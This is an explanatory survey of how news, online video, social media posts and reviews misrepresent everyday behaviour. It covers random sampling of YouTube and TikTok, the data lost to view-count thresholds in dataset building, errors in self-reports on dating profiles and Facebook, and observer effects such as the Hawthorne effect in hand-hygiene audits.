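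Studies disagree on whether coverage rises with deaths across causes. Bomlitz and Brezis (2008), in *Misrepresentation of health risks by mass media*, found a correlation of −0.93 between coverage and deaths across six hazards. They read at least 400 reports per search to estimate how many were relevant, but acknowledge that their choice of hazards may have biased the result. Pilar, Eyler and colleagues (2020), in *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention*, compared ten underlying causes, such as tobacco and firearms, and found almost no correlation in one news database (−0.02) and a weak positive one in another (0.18). *Comparing frequency of online news coverage, worldwide mortality and perceived risk* found a positive correlation with deaths worldwide. Each comparison covers so few causes that adding or dropping a couple could change the result. The finding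 that heart disease is under-reported is more reliable, since it appears in the 1997 study, Isch's data and the 2023 figures.

Trends in coverage are not much better as a guide. Isch found that changes in deaths explained only about 2% of the changes in coverage. *Assessing socio-economic climate impacts from text data* (2026) warns that databases of floods, droughts and similar events compiled from text can show rising damage only because more articles and posts are being published.

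### From skewed text to a skewed model

These counts all show a distortion in text, but whether a model trained on the text has the same distortion depends on how it uses frequencies. Cyc, a large hand-built database of common knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its records from that period included only famous people. A program that treats its records as a fair sample will make that kind of mistake. A language model uses frequencies to predict text, and the skewed frequencies are the right ones for that purpose. Gordon and Van Durme make this point about parsers, which need the frequency of "cat" as the subject of "meow" in text, not the frequency with which cats meow. Only tests of a language model can show whether its answers about the world are also skewed.

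The evidence is indirect even for human readers. Our World in Data cites a survey in which 33% of people who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely followed it. But worried people may seek out crime news, and people in dangerous neighborhoods have reason both to worry and to follow the news.

The available benchmarks are also skewed toward extreme cases. Agencies count murders and plane crashes because they are serious, and newspapers cover them for the same reason. The multiples for these events probably overstate how much text distorts ordinary choices, such as what to have for dinner, but the gap between "was late" and "was on time" suggests that the distortion of ordinary events is not small.

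### What writers take for granted

Skewed text can still reveal what is normal, because writers take normal things for granted. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, and "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them. Gordon and Van Durme recommend extracting knowledge from sentences like these, and from phrases that identify someone in passing, such as "the man I met yesterday", instead of counting direct statements. They don't claim this removes the bias, since "plane that crashed" is still much more common than "plane that landed".

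Omissions can be informative too. Gordon and Van Durme describe research at Oregon State University on rules for inferring what writers leave out. If an article calls someone a Canadian citizen and gives no birthplace, the person was probably born in Canada, because otherwise the writer would probably have written "Egyptian-born Canadian", for example. The inference depends on writers being consistent about what they leave out.

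Gordon and Schubert (2012), in *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*, estimated how often people do things from the way text mentions them. Someone who writes that Bob hasn't slept in two days must think that two days is a long time, so people normally sleep more often than that. Such sentences suggest a minimum frequency. Mentions of the last time something happened suggest a maximum, because someone who showers daily wouldn't write "I took a shower last year". Their program searched a large collection of newspapers, books, blogs and Wikipedia for both patterns, and for explicit phrases such as "every week" or "his daily bread". It then assigned each activity to a category from hourly to yearly, with rules to allow for exaggerations such as not having slept in weeks.

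Two judges rated 200 of the results from 1 (agree that the stated frequency is reasonable) to 5 (disagree). Their averages were 2.45 and 2.46, between leaning towards agreement and being unsure. Labeling everything "daily" scored 3.06 and 3.51, although on a different and probably harder sample. The judges also thought that about 30 of 100 activities the program had marked as not regular could reasonably count as regular. Gordon and Schubert call this good accuracy, which seems generous, but the method does extract information about frequency that simple counts of events in text get badly wrong.

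The judges compared the results with their own sense of what is normal, and nobody checked the results against diaries or sensors. The estimates also apply only to people who do the activity. A typical result is that a person who drives taxis regularly probably does so daily or several times a week. This doesn't show how many people drive taxis, so prevalence would have to come from another source.

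## Random samples and audits of online video

Researchers can compare mentions of crashes with the number transport agencies count, but people who studied online video long lacked even a count of the videos. In 2021, Zuckerman and McGrady wanted to study harmful speech on YouTube but had trouble finding it, even in a collection of channels flagged as extremist. They also couldn't say how common it was on the whole site, because YouTube did not publish its total number of videos.

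Their group's solution was to draw videos at random. A random sample of uploads shows what people upload and gives a benchmark for checking any collection assembled through search or recommendations. It doesn't show how often people do things off camera.

### Guessing video addresses

Every YouTube video's address ends in an 11-character identifier. YouTube appears to assign these at random from 2^64 (about 18.4 quintillion) possibilities, so identifiers are unrelated to a video's age, subject or popularity. In *Dialing for Videos*, McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) generated random identifiers and checked which ones led to a video, which gave every public video the same chance of being found.

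Zuckerman (2023), in *How big is YouTube?*, compares this to drunk dialing. An area code has 10 million possible phone numbers, so if one random call in 100 connects, about 100,000 of the numbers are in use. For YouTube the calculation is

number of videos ≈ possible identifiers × (videos found / identifiers tried)

The first sample took more than 18 trillion tries to find just over 10,000 videos, according to TechSpot, a technology news site citing the BBC. That is one video for every 1.87 billion tries. Dividing 18.4 quintillion by 1.87 billion gives just under 10 billion videos, which agrees with the first estimate in the group's own summary, *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube*.

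The work took months on a university computing cluster, even with shortcuts. For example, YouTube's search engine ignores capitalization, which helped the group test roughly 32,000 identifiers at once. In 2011, other researchers proposed a much faster method that takes a few hours. When an identifier contains a hyphen, the search engine also indexes the part before the hyphen, so a query for a short string finds the videos whose identifiers begin with it. This method misses every video without a hyphen in its identifier, and some researchers doubted that its results were truly random. McGrady and colleagues compared its results with their slower sample, found the two similar enough, and now recommend the faster method.

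In 2025 YouTube provided a rough check on the size estimates when it announced that it had "over 20 billion uploaded videos". Zuckerman and McGrady's group reran its calculation the next day and got 19.4 billion. The group counts only public videos, and YouTube may have included private or deleted ones, so the figures agree about as well as anyone could expect.

In *TubeStats and TokStats*, Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) explain how they adapted the method to TikTok. The first 32 bits of a video's 19-digit identifier, written in binary, give the second at which the user posted it. The researchers pick a random second since TikTok began, generate tens of thousands of possible endings for the identifier, and try each one in an automated web browser. Collecting a sample still takes months. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2026) describes a way to recover more than 99% of the posts from a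 chosen period and uses it to collect the posts from a full hour.

TikTok offers approved researchers an official data tool with a "random" setting. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit in which more than 55% of the videos from that setting were posted on a Saturday, compared with about 14% if posts were spread evenly over the week. Nobody outside the company can tell what other biases the tool has, so researchers have good reason to prefer samples they draw themselves.

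### What people upload

In the mid-2024 sample, the median YouTube video had 41 views, and the estimated total was 14.8 billion videos. According to TechSpot, over 74% of videos in the sample had no comments and 89% had no likes. About 4% had no views. Zuckerman and McGrady suspect that some of these come from phone apps that make it very easy to upload a video, or even a photo, without much thought.

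Half of the videos lasted 64 seconds or less, but the mean was 558 seconds because some were very long. The shorter half therefore contains less than 6% of YouTube's footage. Most hours in a training set will come from long recordings, even if its videos are chosen at random.

McGrady and colleagues also watched a subsample of their first sample and classified it by hand. Nearly 30% of these videos were about video games, the largest category by a wide margin. In the full sample, only about 13% of videos were labeled "gaming" and almost 56% were in "people and blogs", the default category, so an analyst who relied on uploaders' labels would badly underestimate the amount of gaming. About 3% of the hand-classified videos were religious.

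Few uploads look professional. TechSpot reports that 38% showed signs of editing and 14% had a professional set or background, while more than half had shaky camerawork. Only 4% asked viewers to like, comment or subscribe, and 0.21% contained sponsorship or advertising. These figures are second-hand, and TechSpot doesn't explain what counted as a sign of editing, but the differences from popular YouTube are large enough to hold even if the definitions are somewhat vague.

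Several questions in the first list that Zuckerman and McGrady's group drafted for classifying random videos were useless, including those about editing choices and how the uploader made money. The group also cut together a few seconds from each of a dozen random videos. One shows an overexposed living room window while a voice announces that snow is falling. Others show a homemade advertisement for a used BMW and a religious ceremony in an Indian home.

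In *One Platform, Four Languages*, McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025) compared random samples of English, Spanish, Russian and Hindi videos. The Hindi sample had the largest share of videos with zero or one view but the smallest share with zero or one like. One explanation is that the few viewers know the person in the video. Zuckerman and McGrady report that comments on such videos included terms of endearment, which suggested that the commenters were spouses or relatives. They are still testing whether many Hindi speakers use public videos as messages to friends and family, perhaps because video is easier for people who read little or find it awkward to type in their own script.

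Someone who sends a short clip to a cousin has less to gain by pretending, because the cousin already knows what the house looks like. Such clips are probably closer to ordinary life than a popular cooking channel is, though the samples provide no direct test of this.

### How much a threshold excludes

People who build video datasets often use search rank and view counts to find clear footage on a known subject. Miech, Zhukov and colleagues, for example, built *HowTo100M* (2019), a large collection of narrated instructional videos, by searching YouTube for a long list of tasks from the how-to site WikiHow and keeping only highly ranked results. They also dropped videos with very few views, on the grounds that these tend to be of poor quality.

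The random samples show how much of YouTube a minimum view count would remove. IntoTheMinds' *Research reveals YouTube's most secret stats*, a blog post about the first sample, gives the shares of videos below 100 and 10,000 views, and the group's own summary gives the share above 1,000. On TubeStats, the group's public website for looking up how a view count ranks, a video with 150 views is at the 68th percentile.

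| Minimum number of views | Share of YouTube videos excluded | Source sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 65% | first sample |
| 150 | about 68% | TubeStats |
| 1,000 | about 87% | first sample |
| 10,000 | about 96% | first sample |

Even a minimum of 100 views therefore excludes about two-thirds of all YouTube videos. Raising the minimum to 150 makes little further difference. People who make tutorials want an audience more often than other uploaders do, so a minimum of 100 views probably excludes a smaller share of tutorials, though it would still exclude the clip in which a man shows his brother how to bleed the radiators.

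View counts also depend on a video's age and language. More than half of the Hindi sample dated from 2023, so many of those videos had little time to collect views, and a minimum view count would remove more Hindi videos than English ones. Even without a minimum view count, a dataset builder who searches in English excludes most of the site, since only about 28% of videos are in English. If English videos were no more popular than others, those with at least 100 views would make up about a tenth of YouTube, but they probably are more popular, so the share is likely somewhat higher.

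Requiring speech narrows the collection further. Zuckerman and McGrady say that more than half of videos have no caption data, and TechSpot reports that 40% are music with no voice-over. According to reporting that Zuckerman and McGrady cite, OpenAI built its transcription program, Whisper, to turn YouTube videos into training text for language models. A silent video of someone washing up adds nothing to a collection of transcripts, however many views it has.

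Search rank can exclude far more videos than a minimum view count does. Suppose a builder runs 20,000 searches and keeps the first 200 results of each. That yields at most 4 million videos, or about 0.02% of the 19.4 billion on YouTube. Most of the rest have nothing to do with the searches, so this share doesn't measure bias, which depends on which videos of the task rank near the top. Zheng and colleagues warn that YouTube has a commercial reason to rank popular videos highly, and that its search engine may return only videos above some threshold of popularity. If so, a builder who then applies a minimum view count may remove few videos and wrongly conclude that the rule had little effect.

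### Searching for ordinary acts

Computer vision researchers trying to teach programs to recognize everyday behavior found that search was a poor way to find videos of it. Sigurdsson, Varol and colleagues (2016) noted in *Hollywood in Homes* that a search for something like drinking from a cup mostly returned entertaining and often atypical videos. They reasoned that people have no reason to upload boring videos because those videos attract no viewers.

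The random samples contradict the second half of that argument, because people upload boring videos by the billion. A better explanation is that search can't find these videos. People don't title a birthday video "drinking from a cup", and many don't write a title at all. Zuckerman and McGrady mention art projects that find forgotten videos by searching for strings such as "IMG_" and "MOV_", which cameras put in file names and some uploaders don't remove. Some of those videos probably show someone drinking from a cup, but a search for that act won't find them.

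Video titles have the same reporting bias as captions, but omissions have more serious consequences when dataset builders depend on titles to find videos. An omission in the title keeps the whole video out of the dataset, whereas a cup omitted from a caption is still in the picture.

Sigurdsson and colleagues paid online workers to write short scripts about everyday household activities and others to act them out on camera in their own homes. The resulting dataset, Charades, shows real kitchens and living rooms with clutter that would be hard to reproduce in a studio. But because the actors were following scripts, how often a person in Charades opens a refrigerator depends on what the scriptwriters wrote, and can't be used to estimate how often people do so at home.

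*STAIR Actions* (Yoshikawa, Lin and Takeuchi, 2018), another dataset of household actions, combines YouTube clips with clips that paid workers made to order. Its builders aimed for similar numbers of clips for each action, which is sensible for training a program to tell actions apart but removes any information about how common each action is. If a model trained on the collection were used to estimate how people spend their evenings, the estimate would reflect the builders' quotas.

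Both projects began with a list of actions. Searching for listed actions favors examples that an uploader thought worth naming, and the finished dataset omits any act that nobody thought to list. In *From Lifestyle Vlogs to Everyday Interactions* (2017), Fouhey, Kuo and colleagues instead started by collecting lifestyle vlogs, in which people film their routines at home, and then labeled what appeared in them, focusing on what people's hands were touching. A morning-routine video is a good place to find someone opening a refrigerator. The refrigerator isn't the subject, so the uploader has no need to mention it in the title and no particular reason to open it in an unusual way.

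Vlogs are still performances, though. To film herself waking up, a vlogger usually has to get up, set up the camera and go back to bed. Her grip on the refrigerator door may be natural even if her breakfast, her pajamas and the time on the clock are staged. Fouhey and colleagues' approach should therefore work much better for studying small physical movements than for estimating what people eat or when they get up. Other researchers have avoided both search and scripts by handing out wearable cameras, but their participants know they are taking part in a study.

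### Before and after the upload

Selection after upload is large, and the random samples can be used to estimate it roughly. Suppose a developer collects videos by following what people watch, so that a video's chance of inclusion is proportional to its views. In the first sample, according to IntoTheMinds, the 3.67% of videos with at least 10,000 views received 93.61% of all views. The odds that a video the developer picks comes from this group are therefore about 14.6 to 1, compared with about 1 to 26 for a video drawn at random. The ratio of these odds is about 385, so the average video in the popular group is about 385 times as likely to be collected as the average video outside it.

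Another random sample could give a considerably different ratio, because sixteen videos accounted for more than half of all views in that sample of about 10,000, according to the group's summary. But the ratio would have to be wrong by a very large factor to make this kind of selection unimportant.

Recommendations also favor popular videos. Pew Research Center (2018) followed chains of recommended videos on YouTube. The starting videos averaged just over 8 million views, the first recommendations nearly 30 million, and the fifth and last more than 40 million. YouTube may have changed its system since then, and Pew's starting videos were already very popular, so the numbers don't describe what a viewer would see today. Still, a program that collects videos by following recommendations could quickly drift away from the typical upload.

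The 385-fold difference between popular and unpopular videos doesn't measure how much the behavior in them differs. If people in popular videos ate, argued and washed up just as people in unpopular ones do, selecting by popularity would not bias an estimate of ordinary behavior. The differences in editing and sponsorship suggest that they behave differently, but the published classifications cover video games, music and camerawork, and none compares household behavior at different view counts. A researcher could make that comparison with the existing samples by watching a few thousand videos from each group.

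The random samples provide much less information about selection before upload, because they include only public videos. They do show how little of what people do reaches YouTube. In mid-2024 the site held about 2.3 billion hours of public video, or roughly 17 minutes for each of the world's 8 billion people. That total had built up over almost twenty years, and much of it is video games and music. A tiny share isn't necessarily biased, but people clearly don't film birthdays and ordinary days at the same rate. Measuring the difference requires comparing the uploads with diaries, surveys or sensor data.

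A random sample of videos gives each video the same weight, so a teenager who posts 500 gaming clips counts 500 times as much as a grandmother who posts one video of a christening. Nearly 30% of the classified videos concern video games, but this doesn't mean that 30% of uploaders play them or that people spend 30% of their time playing. Weighting each video by the inverse of its uploader's total would give each uploader equal influence, but the sample would still leave out people who never upload.

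A random sample is also a poor way to find a particular act. If an act appears in one video in 100,000, YouTube has about 194,000 videos of it, more than enough to train a program to recognize it, but a random sample of 10,000 videos would probably contain none. Dataset builders therefore keep using search, despite its faults. They could compare their search results with a random sample in age, length, language and views to see how unusual the results are. Zheng and colleagues say their random samples already serve researchers as this kind of baseline.

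Such comparisons may get harder. YouTube now slows down or blocks automated queries more quickly, which Zheng and colleagues attribute partly to AI companies scraping the site for training data. A change in how YouTube delivers video has also interfered with the software the group uses to download audio and metadata.

Metadata can't answer the most important questions about behavior. A view count and a duration don't show whether the uploader cut out an argument, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that metadata can't adequately describe what a video contains. Watching the video helps, since a viewer can often spot a cut, but no viewer can tell from an unbroken shot of a family dinner that it was the third take or that the children had been told to put their phones away.

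## Social media posts compared with diaries, surveys and measurements

Several studies compare what people post with another measure of the same people, which gives some idea of how far self-presentation distorts the record. The second measure is useful because a post may not show what was changed for the audience. Nobody can tell from a video, for example, whether a family put its phones away for the camera, but a researcher can check the height a man claims on a dating site by measuring him.

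Much of this work takes its theory from *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), in which the sociologist Erving Goffman compared social life to the theater. In Goffman's account, people change their performance to suit whoever is present. A waiter may be deferential in the dining room and mock the same customers in the kitchen. *The New Face of Presentation* (Vrabel, 2010) is one of many works that apply the idea to Facebook.

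Hogan (2010) argued in *The Presentation of Self in the Age of Social Media* that much of what people do online is an exhibition rather than a performance in Goffman's sense. A live performer can watch the audience and adjust, but someone who uploads holiday photographs isn't there when others view the stored pictures later. In Hogan's account, the site's software acts as a curator that selects which items each visitor sees. Most posts that end up in training data are exhibitions of this kind.

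In theory, people should present themselves more favorably in an online profile than in conversation, because they can edit a profile for as long as they like and nobody sees them blush. But a false claim in a profile leaves evidence, and friends who know the truth may read it, which may discourage lying. Theory alone doesn't settle which effect is stronger.

### Dating profiles and a tape measure

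Toma, Hancock and Ellison (2008), in *Separating Fact From Fiction*, studied 40 men and 40 women in New York who had profiles on dating sites. The advertisements for the study didn't mention deception. Each participant rated the accuracy of each item on a printout of their profile. The researchers then measured the participants' height and weight and took their ages from their driver's licenses.

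A height counted as wrong if it was off by more than half an inch, and a weight if it was off by more than five pounds. Of the participants, 81% gave a wrong height, weight or age. Weight was wrong for 60%, height for 48% and age for 19%. Most errors were small, averaging about three-quarters of an inch, nine pounds and half a year. On average, men overstated their height by about half an inch and women understated their weight by about 8.5 pounds. The largest error in height was three inches, and one person was 35 pounds heavier than they had claimed.

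Averaging the men's profile heights would therefore overestimate their height by about half an inch, but ranking people by profile height would produce few serious mistakes. A statistical model using profile height and sex accounted for 96% of the variation in measured height, although sex alone explains a good deal of that.

Toma and colleagues conclude that the errors were deliberate, because they mostly ran in the flattering direction and participants whose facts were further off tended to rate them as less accurate. The correlation was strong for age (−0.73) and weak for weight (−0.30) and height (−0.22). However, participants rated how well each item described them at the time of the study. Someone who had gained ten pounds since writing the profile would honestly give the weight a low rating, and outdated profiles also tend to understate age and weight. Outdated information doesn't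 explain the errors in height. The distinction matters when inferring people's values from their profiles, because deliberately adding half an inch is evidence that a man would like to be taller, while an outdated weight is little evidence of what someone wants.

Errors may be larger in other kinds of posts. Daters hope to meet the people who read their profiles, and those people would notice a large lie in person. Strangers who see a photograph of someone's kitchen usually can't compare it with the real one. Participants also rated their photographs as the least accurate part of their profiles, at 4.28 out of 5, compared with 4.94 for facts such as marital status and children. Only about a third of the people invited came to the laboratory, so the study may have missed those who lied most.

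### Whether profiles show the ideal self

The best-known evidence against the idea that people misrepresent themselves online comes from *Facebook Profiles Reflect Actual Personality, Not Self-Idealization* (Back, Stopfer and colleagues, 2010). The researchers recruited 236 social network users aged 17 to 22 in the United States and Germany, and saved their profiles before mentioning them, so that nobody could edit theirs first. Nine or ten students in each country then looked through the profiles from that country and rated each owner on five broad personality traits.

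The researchers compared these impressions with an estimate of each owner's actual personality and with the owner's description of their ideal self. They estimated actual personality from the owners' questionnaire answers in the German sample, and from those answers combined with reports from four friends in the American one. If owners mainly used their profiles to present an ideal self, the students' impressions should have matched that ideal even after the researchers accounted for actual personality.

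| Trait | Correlation of impressions with actual personality | Correlation with ideal self, after accounting for actual personality |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Extraversion | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Agreeableness | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Neuroticism | 0.13 | 0.11 |

None of the correlations in the last column was statistically significant. Gosling, Augustine and colleagues (2011), in *Manifestations of Personality in Online Social Networks*, also found links between personality and the information visible on people's profiles. Strangers can evidently learn something true about people from their profiles, so the claim that profiles are mostly fiction looks wrong, at least for students at that time.

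But a correlation only shows whether profiles put people in roughly the right order. If every student's profile made its owner look one point more agreeable than they were, every correlation in the table would stay the same. The dating study found this kind of error: heights were in nearly the right order, but the men's average was too high. Back and colleagues have good evidence that profiles reveal differences between people, but much weaker evidence that profiles show how agreeable or hardworking people are on average. A model that learns what is typical needs accurate information about those averages.

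The measure of actual personality is also partly a self-report. A student who exaggerates how organized she is on Facebook may do the same on a questionnaire, and her profile would then appear accurate. Reports from friends guard against this in the American sample, but only if the friends haven't been misled too.

Neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel low, was the hardest trait to judge from Facebook profiles. Back and colleagues point out that strangers also have trouble judging it in person, so people may hide anxiety everywhere, not just on Facebook.

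### Feelings that people keep to themselves

According to Medical Xpress (2010), the psychologist Alexander Jordan noticed that some friends felt worse about their own lives after reading other people's Facebook posts. He wondered whether people generally believe that others are happier than they are. Jordan and colleagues (2011) tested this in four studies, reported in *Misery has more company than people think*, but none of the studies examined posts directly.

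Participants in the first study said they hid their negative emotions more than their positive ones. In the next study, people underestimated how many of their peers had gone through common negative experiences, but not how many had gone through positive ones. They also underestimated the negative emotions of people they knew well and overestimated the positive ones, partly because those people suppressed their negative feelings more. People who gave lower estimates of others' unhappiness were also lonelier and less satisfied with life, though these results don't establish which caused which.

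The participants knew from their own lives that people hide bad moods, but still didn't allow for it enough when judging others. Someone estimating how people feel from cheerful public posts is likely to make the same mistake. A language model may do the same, but to what extent is less clear, because its training data also include anonymous forums where people complain freely.

A preregistered replication, *The Complex Misestimation of Others' Emotions* (2025), reports that people underestimate how common others' emotional experiences are but overestimate how intense they are. In *Overestimation of other's emotions*, Genzer, Rubin and colleagues (2026) also found, across seven studies with 2,866 participants, that people tended to rate others' emotions as stronger than those others did themselves. If this also applies to written posts, and developers pay outsiders to label the emotions in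 them, the labeled data would leave out many bad days and exaggerate the feelings that remain.

Jordan and colleagues used the peers' own reports of their emotions as the benchmark. Someone who hides sadness from friends may also hide some of it on a questionnaire, just as survey respondents underreport stigmatized conduct. That would make the real gap larger than the measured one. The real gap would be smaller if people exaggerate their troubles to psychologists, but that seems less likely.

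A more direct test would be to prompt people on their phones at random moments, ask what they are doing and how they feel, and compare the answers with what the same people post that week. This would reduce errors of memory and record many ordinary events, such as dinners, that people don't think are worth posting. It would still miss some moments, because people don't answer surveys in the middle of an argument and may leave out whatever embarrasses them. An analyst who treated the answers as a complete record would underestimate how much the posts leave out.

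### A few people write most of the posts

The comparisons so far concern how people present themselves, but who posts is a separate source of distortion. Even if every post on a site were candid, the posts could misrepresent its users if a few of them wrote nearly everything.

A small share of users writes most political posts. The psychologist Jay Van Bavel, in an article quoted in Birchtree's *It's just a slice*, says that 10% of users produce roughly 97% of political tweets. University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) gives a similar figure, over 90% of political content from 10% of users. It takes its name for the problem from Van Bavel's research, so its figure probably isn't independent confirmation. Neither figure measures how concentrated posts about meals or holidays are.

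If 10% of users write 97% of the tweets, the average person in that group writes about 290 times as many as the average person outside it. Suppose half of the heavy posters and a tenth of everyone else are furious about some issue. Then 14% of users are furious, but they write about 49% of the tweets, even if nobody exaggerates.

Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024), in *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, argue that social media gives people false ideas of what others think, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Norms on social media tend to be more extreme than norms offline, and people mistake the online norms for the offline ones. In a passage quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Social media makes you weird* (2024), they cite research finding that 3% of active accounts are toxic but produce 33% of all content, and that 74% of online conflicts start in 1% of communities.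 They also blame site design and algorithms, which often amplify extreme posts because those posts attract attention.

Readers seem to confuse the share of posts with the share of people. Lee, Neumann and colleagues surveyed 1,090 American adults and compared their guesses with platform data. According to SciTechDaily's *Why social media feels so toxic even when it isn't*, participants thought toxic commenters on Reddit were 13 times as common as they are. Some of that error may have little to do with Reddit, since people often overestimate small percentages. Still, an overestimate is what we would expect when a few users write a large share of the posts.

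Giving every account the same total weight would correct for volume, as with YouTube uploaders. In the example above, the furious share of the tweets would fall from 49% to 14%, assuming everyone tweets at least once. But developers often collect text without reliable information about who wrote it.

### Very good and very bad reviews

Online reviews are useful for studying selection because people choose whether to write them. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, collected over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. On most platforms, the majority of ratings were at the positive end of the scale, with some at the negative end and few in between.

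Netzer argues, in a summary by Columbia Business School, that the opinions of so many customers should look more like a normal distribution, with most ratings in the middle. This argument is not strong by itself, because people buy what they expect to like, so a large majority of customers may really be satisfied. But that doesn't explain why there are more furious reviews than lukewarm ones.

Differences between platforms are better evidence of selection, since ratings are more polarized where customers are choosier about what they review. People who review many products also give a more representative picture than people who review few, and Schoenmueller and colleagues suggest that platforms give frequent reviewers more weight. They recommend that shoppers pay more attention to the number of reviews than to the average rating, because the number seems to reflect customers' preferences better.

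This advice is the opposite of the remedy for political tweets, where the heavy posters are the problem. A woman who reviews everything she buys includes the adequate kettle as well as the defective one, so whether she reviews a product hardly depends on how she felt about it. A man who posts about politics forty times a day isn't covering a wider range of his opinions, and he probably feels more strongly than people who post once a month, so his frequent posting gives an unusual person more influence. Even for reviews the advice has a drawback, because people who review everything they buy are unlikely to be typical shoppers.

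The mix of people writing can also change from day to day. Bayerl, Schoenmueller and colleagues (2025) found in *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews* that reviews written at weekends are more negative, which they attribute to different people choosing to write them. An analyst who didn't know this might conclude that products or service are worse at weekends.

*Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* reports that ratings become less extreme and more representative when customers are asked for reviews. People with moderate opinions of a product have little reason to write a review unless asked. Similarly, annotators writing image captions mentioned number and position far more often once the instructions asked for them.

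### Cheerful profiles and angry feeds

Social media can make people's lives look happier, and their opinions angrier, than they are. Both can happen because cheerful posts are mostly about the writer and angry posts are mostly about other people. A man can post a photograph of his daughter's birthday that leaves out the tantrum over the cake, and ten minutes later call a politician a crook. Readers of the second post don't see the hours in which he didn't think about politics.

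The people a user is trying to impress also vary from one platform to the next, according to *Self-presentation in social media*, a review of this research. A rant that earns approval from like-minded strangers may start a quarrel among relatives, so people have a reason to be pleasant on sites where their relatives read their posts. The writers probably differ too, since many ordinary users maintain a flattering profile, while a small minority writes most of the political posts.

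The subject of a post can't fully explain the anger in it. Van Bavel observes in *Are a few people ruining the internet for the rest of us?* that people online seem just as furious about the finale of a television series as about serious problems. People can also condemn someone to show their friends which side they are on, and posts written for that reason overstate how angry the writers are in private.

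These distortions need different corrections. Giving every account equal weight would reduce the anger in a collection of posts, because a few accounts produce much of it. It would do little about the cheerfulness, because nearly everyone with a profile contributes to it. To correct the cheerfulness, the developer would need to know how much worse people's lives are than their profiles suggest, and the dating study could supply such a figure only for height, weight and age.

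## Experiments on people who know they are watched or recorded

To measure how being seen changes behavior, researchers vary whether people are observed, or whether they know it, and compare what they do in each case. The difference estimates reactivity, the audience term in the earlier formula for inferred wants. Checking a record for accuracy can catch a man who added half an inch to his height on a dating site, but it can't detect reactivity, because a kitchen that a family tidied for the camera really is tidy.

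### Measuring what people do unobserved

The comparison requires data on people who don't think anyone is collecting data. Linguists want to know how people talk when nobody is systematically observing them, but they can only find out by systematic observation, a problem the linguist William Labov called the observer's paradox. In New York in the 1960s, Labov got around this by asking department store clerks for goods that he knew were on the fourth floor. He then noted, out of their sight, whether they had pronounced the r's in "fourth floor". The clerks thought they were helping a customer, but they may have spoken more carefully to a customer than they did at home.

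Hospitals face the same problem when they check whether staff clean their hands. Purssell, Drey and colleagues (2020), in *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, reviewed nine studies that compared routine audits with covert observers, closed-circuit television or electronic monitoring. Staff may recognize a covert observer. A trial of hand hygiene posters, *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, gave its observers a cover story and limited their sessions to 15 minutes, because earlier work suggested that staff clean their hands more often once an observer has been present for about that long.

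Most electronic systems also detect only three of the five situations in which the World Health Organization wants staff to clean their hands, and they can't tell whether someone did it thoroughly. None of the nine studies fully explained how its researchers had checked the accuracy of the comparison method. If staff suspect that someone is monitoring them, the "unobserved" figure is too high and the study underestimates the effect of observation.

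### The lighting experiments at Hawthorne

Researchers often call reactivity the Hawthorne effect, after Western Electric's Hawthorne telephone equipment factory near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers there varied the lighting for women who assembled relays and wound coils. Textbooks later reported that output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, because the women responded to the attention.

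Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, used data from the lighting experiments that historians had believed were lost, which they found in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. The data don't show the famous pattern. The factory changed its lamps on Sundays, so the women first worked under new lighting on Mondays. Output rose sharply from Saturday to Monday after these changes, but it rose just as much when the lighting stayed the same, because little got done on Saturdays.

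The slower changes in output also look misleadingly like a response to attention. In the first year, output rose by about 10% during the experiments and fell when they stopped for the summer. The next year, it also rose in two rooms that were no longer part of the experiment, and it fell in all three rooms when summer came.

Weak traces of an effect remain. Levitt and List found that, after accounting for trends, output was 3–4% higher during the experiments than before they began, but this difference disappeared under stricter controls for room and month. The women also responded more to artificial light, which the engineers controlled, than to daylight, though a typical change in artificial light altered output by less than 1%. The data can't show how the women worked unmonitored, because their output was already being recorded before the engineers changed the lamps.

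The term "Hawthorne effect" is now used for many other situations. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found 19 studies designed to measure how taking part in research changes behavior, and 12 of them reported at least some statistically significant effect. The eight studies of people who were observed, or who knew that someone was studying them, gave a pooled odds ratio of 1.21, which would raise the share of people doing something from 50% to about 55%. The five randomized trials in the analysis gave a ratio of only 1.06, which could be due to chance. The four observational studies gave 1.29, but all four studied health workers and none of the trials did, so it is unclear whether the design or the setting explains the difference.

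McCambridge and colleagues warn against relying on the pooled figures, because the studies differ so much in what people were doing and how researchers observed them. They doubt that there is a single Hawthorne effect. We therefore can't use their average as a correction for cooking videos, and we learn more by looking at when the effect is large.

### Washing hands for the auditor

Hand hygiene is one of the clearest cases of a large effect. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014) used an electronic system to log every use of soap and hand rub in two hospital units for eight months and to track where the auditors went. Dispensers within sight of an auditor averaged 3.75 uses an hour, compared with 1.48 for dispensers out of sight at the same time. The rate was 1.50 in the minutes before an auditor arrived, so the auditors weren't just arriving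 at busy times. Use inside patient rooms did not change significantly.

Researchers in other hospitals have found similar gaps. *Out of sight, out of mind*, by Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, covers two transplant wards, and *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* covers an intensive care unit in São Paulo. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) used Wi-Fi-connected dispensers in a German intensive care unit for *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*.

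| Setting | Measure | Auditor present | No auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units of an acute care hospital | Uses per dispenser per hour | 3.75 | 1.48 |
| Two transplant wards | Uses per hour in the room nearest the auditor | 9.86 | 3.98 |
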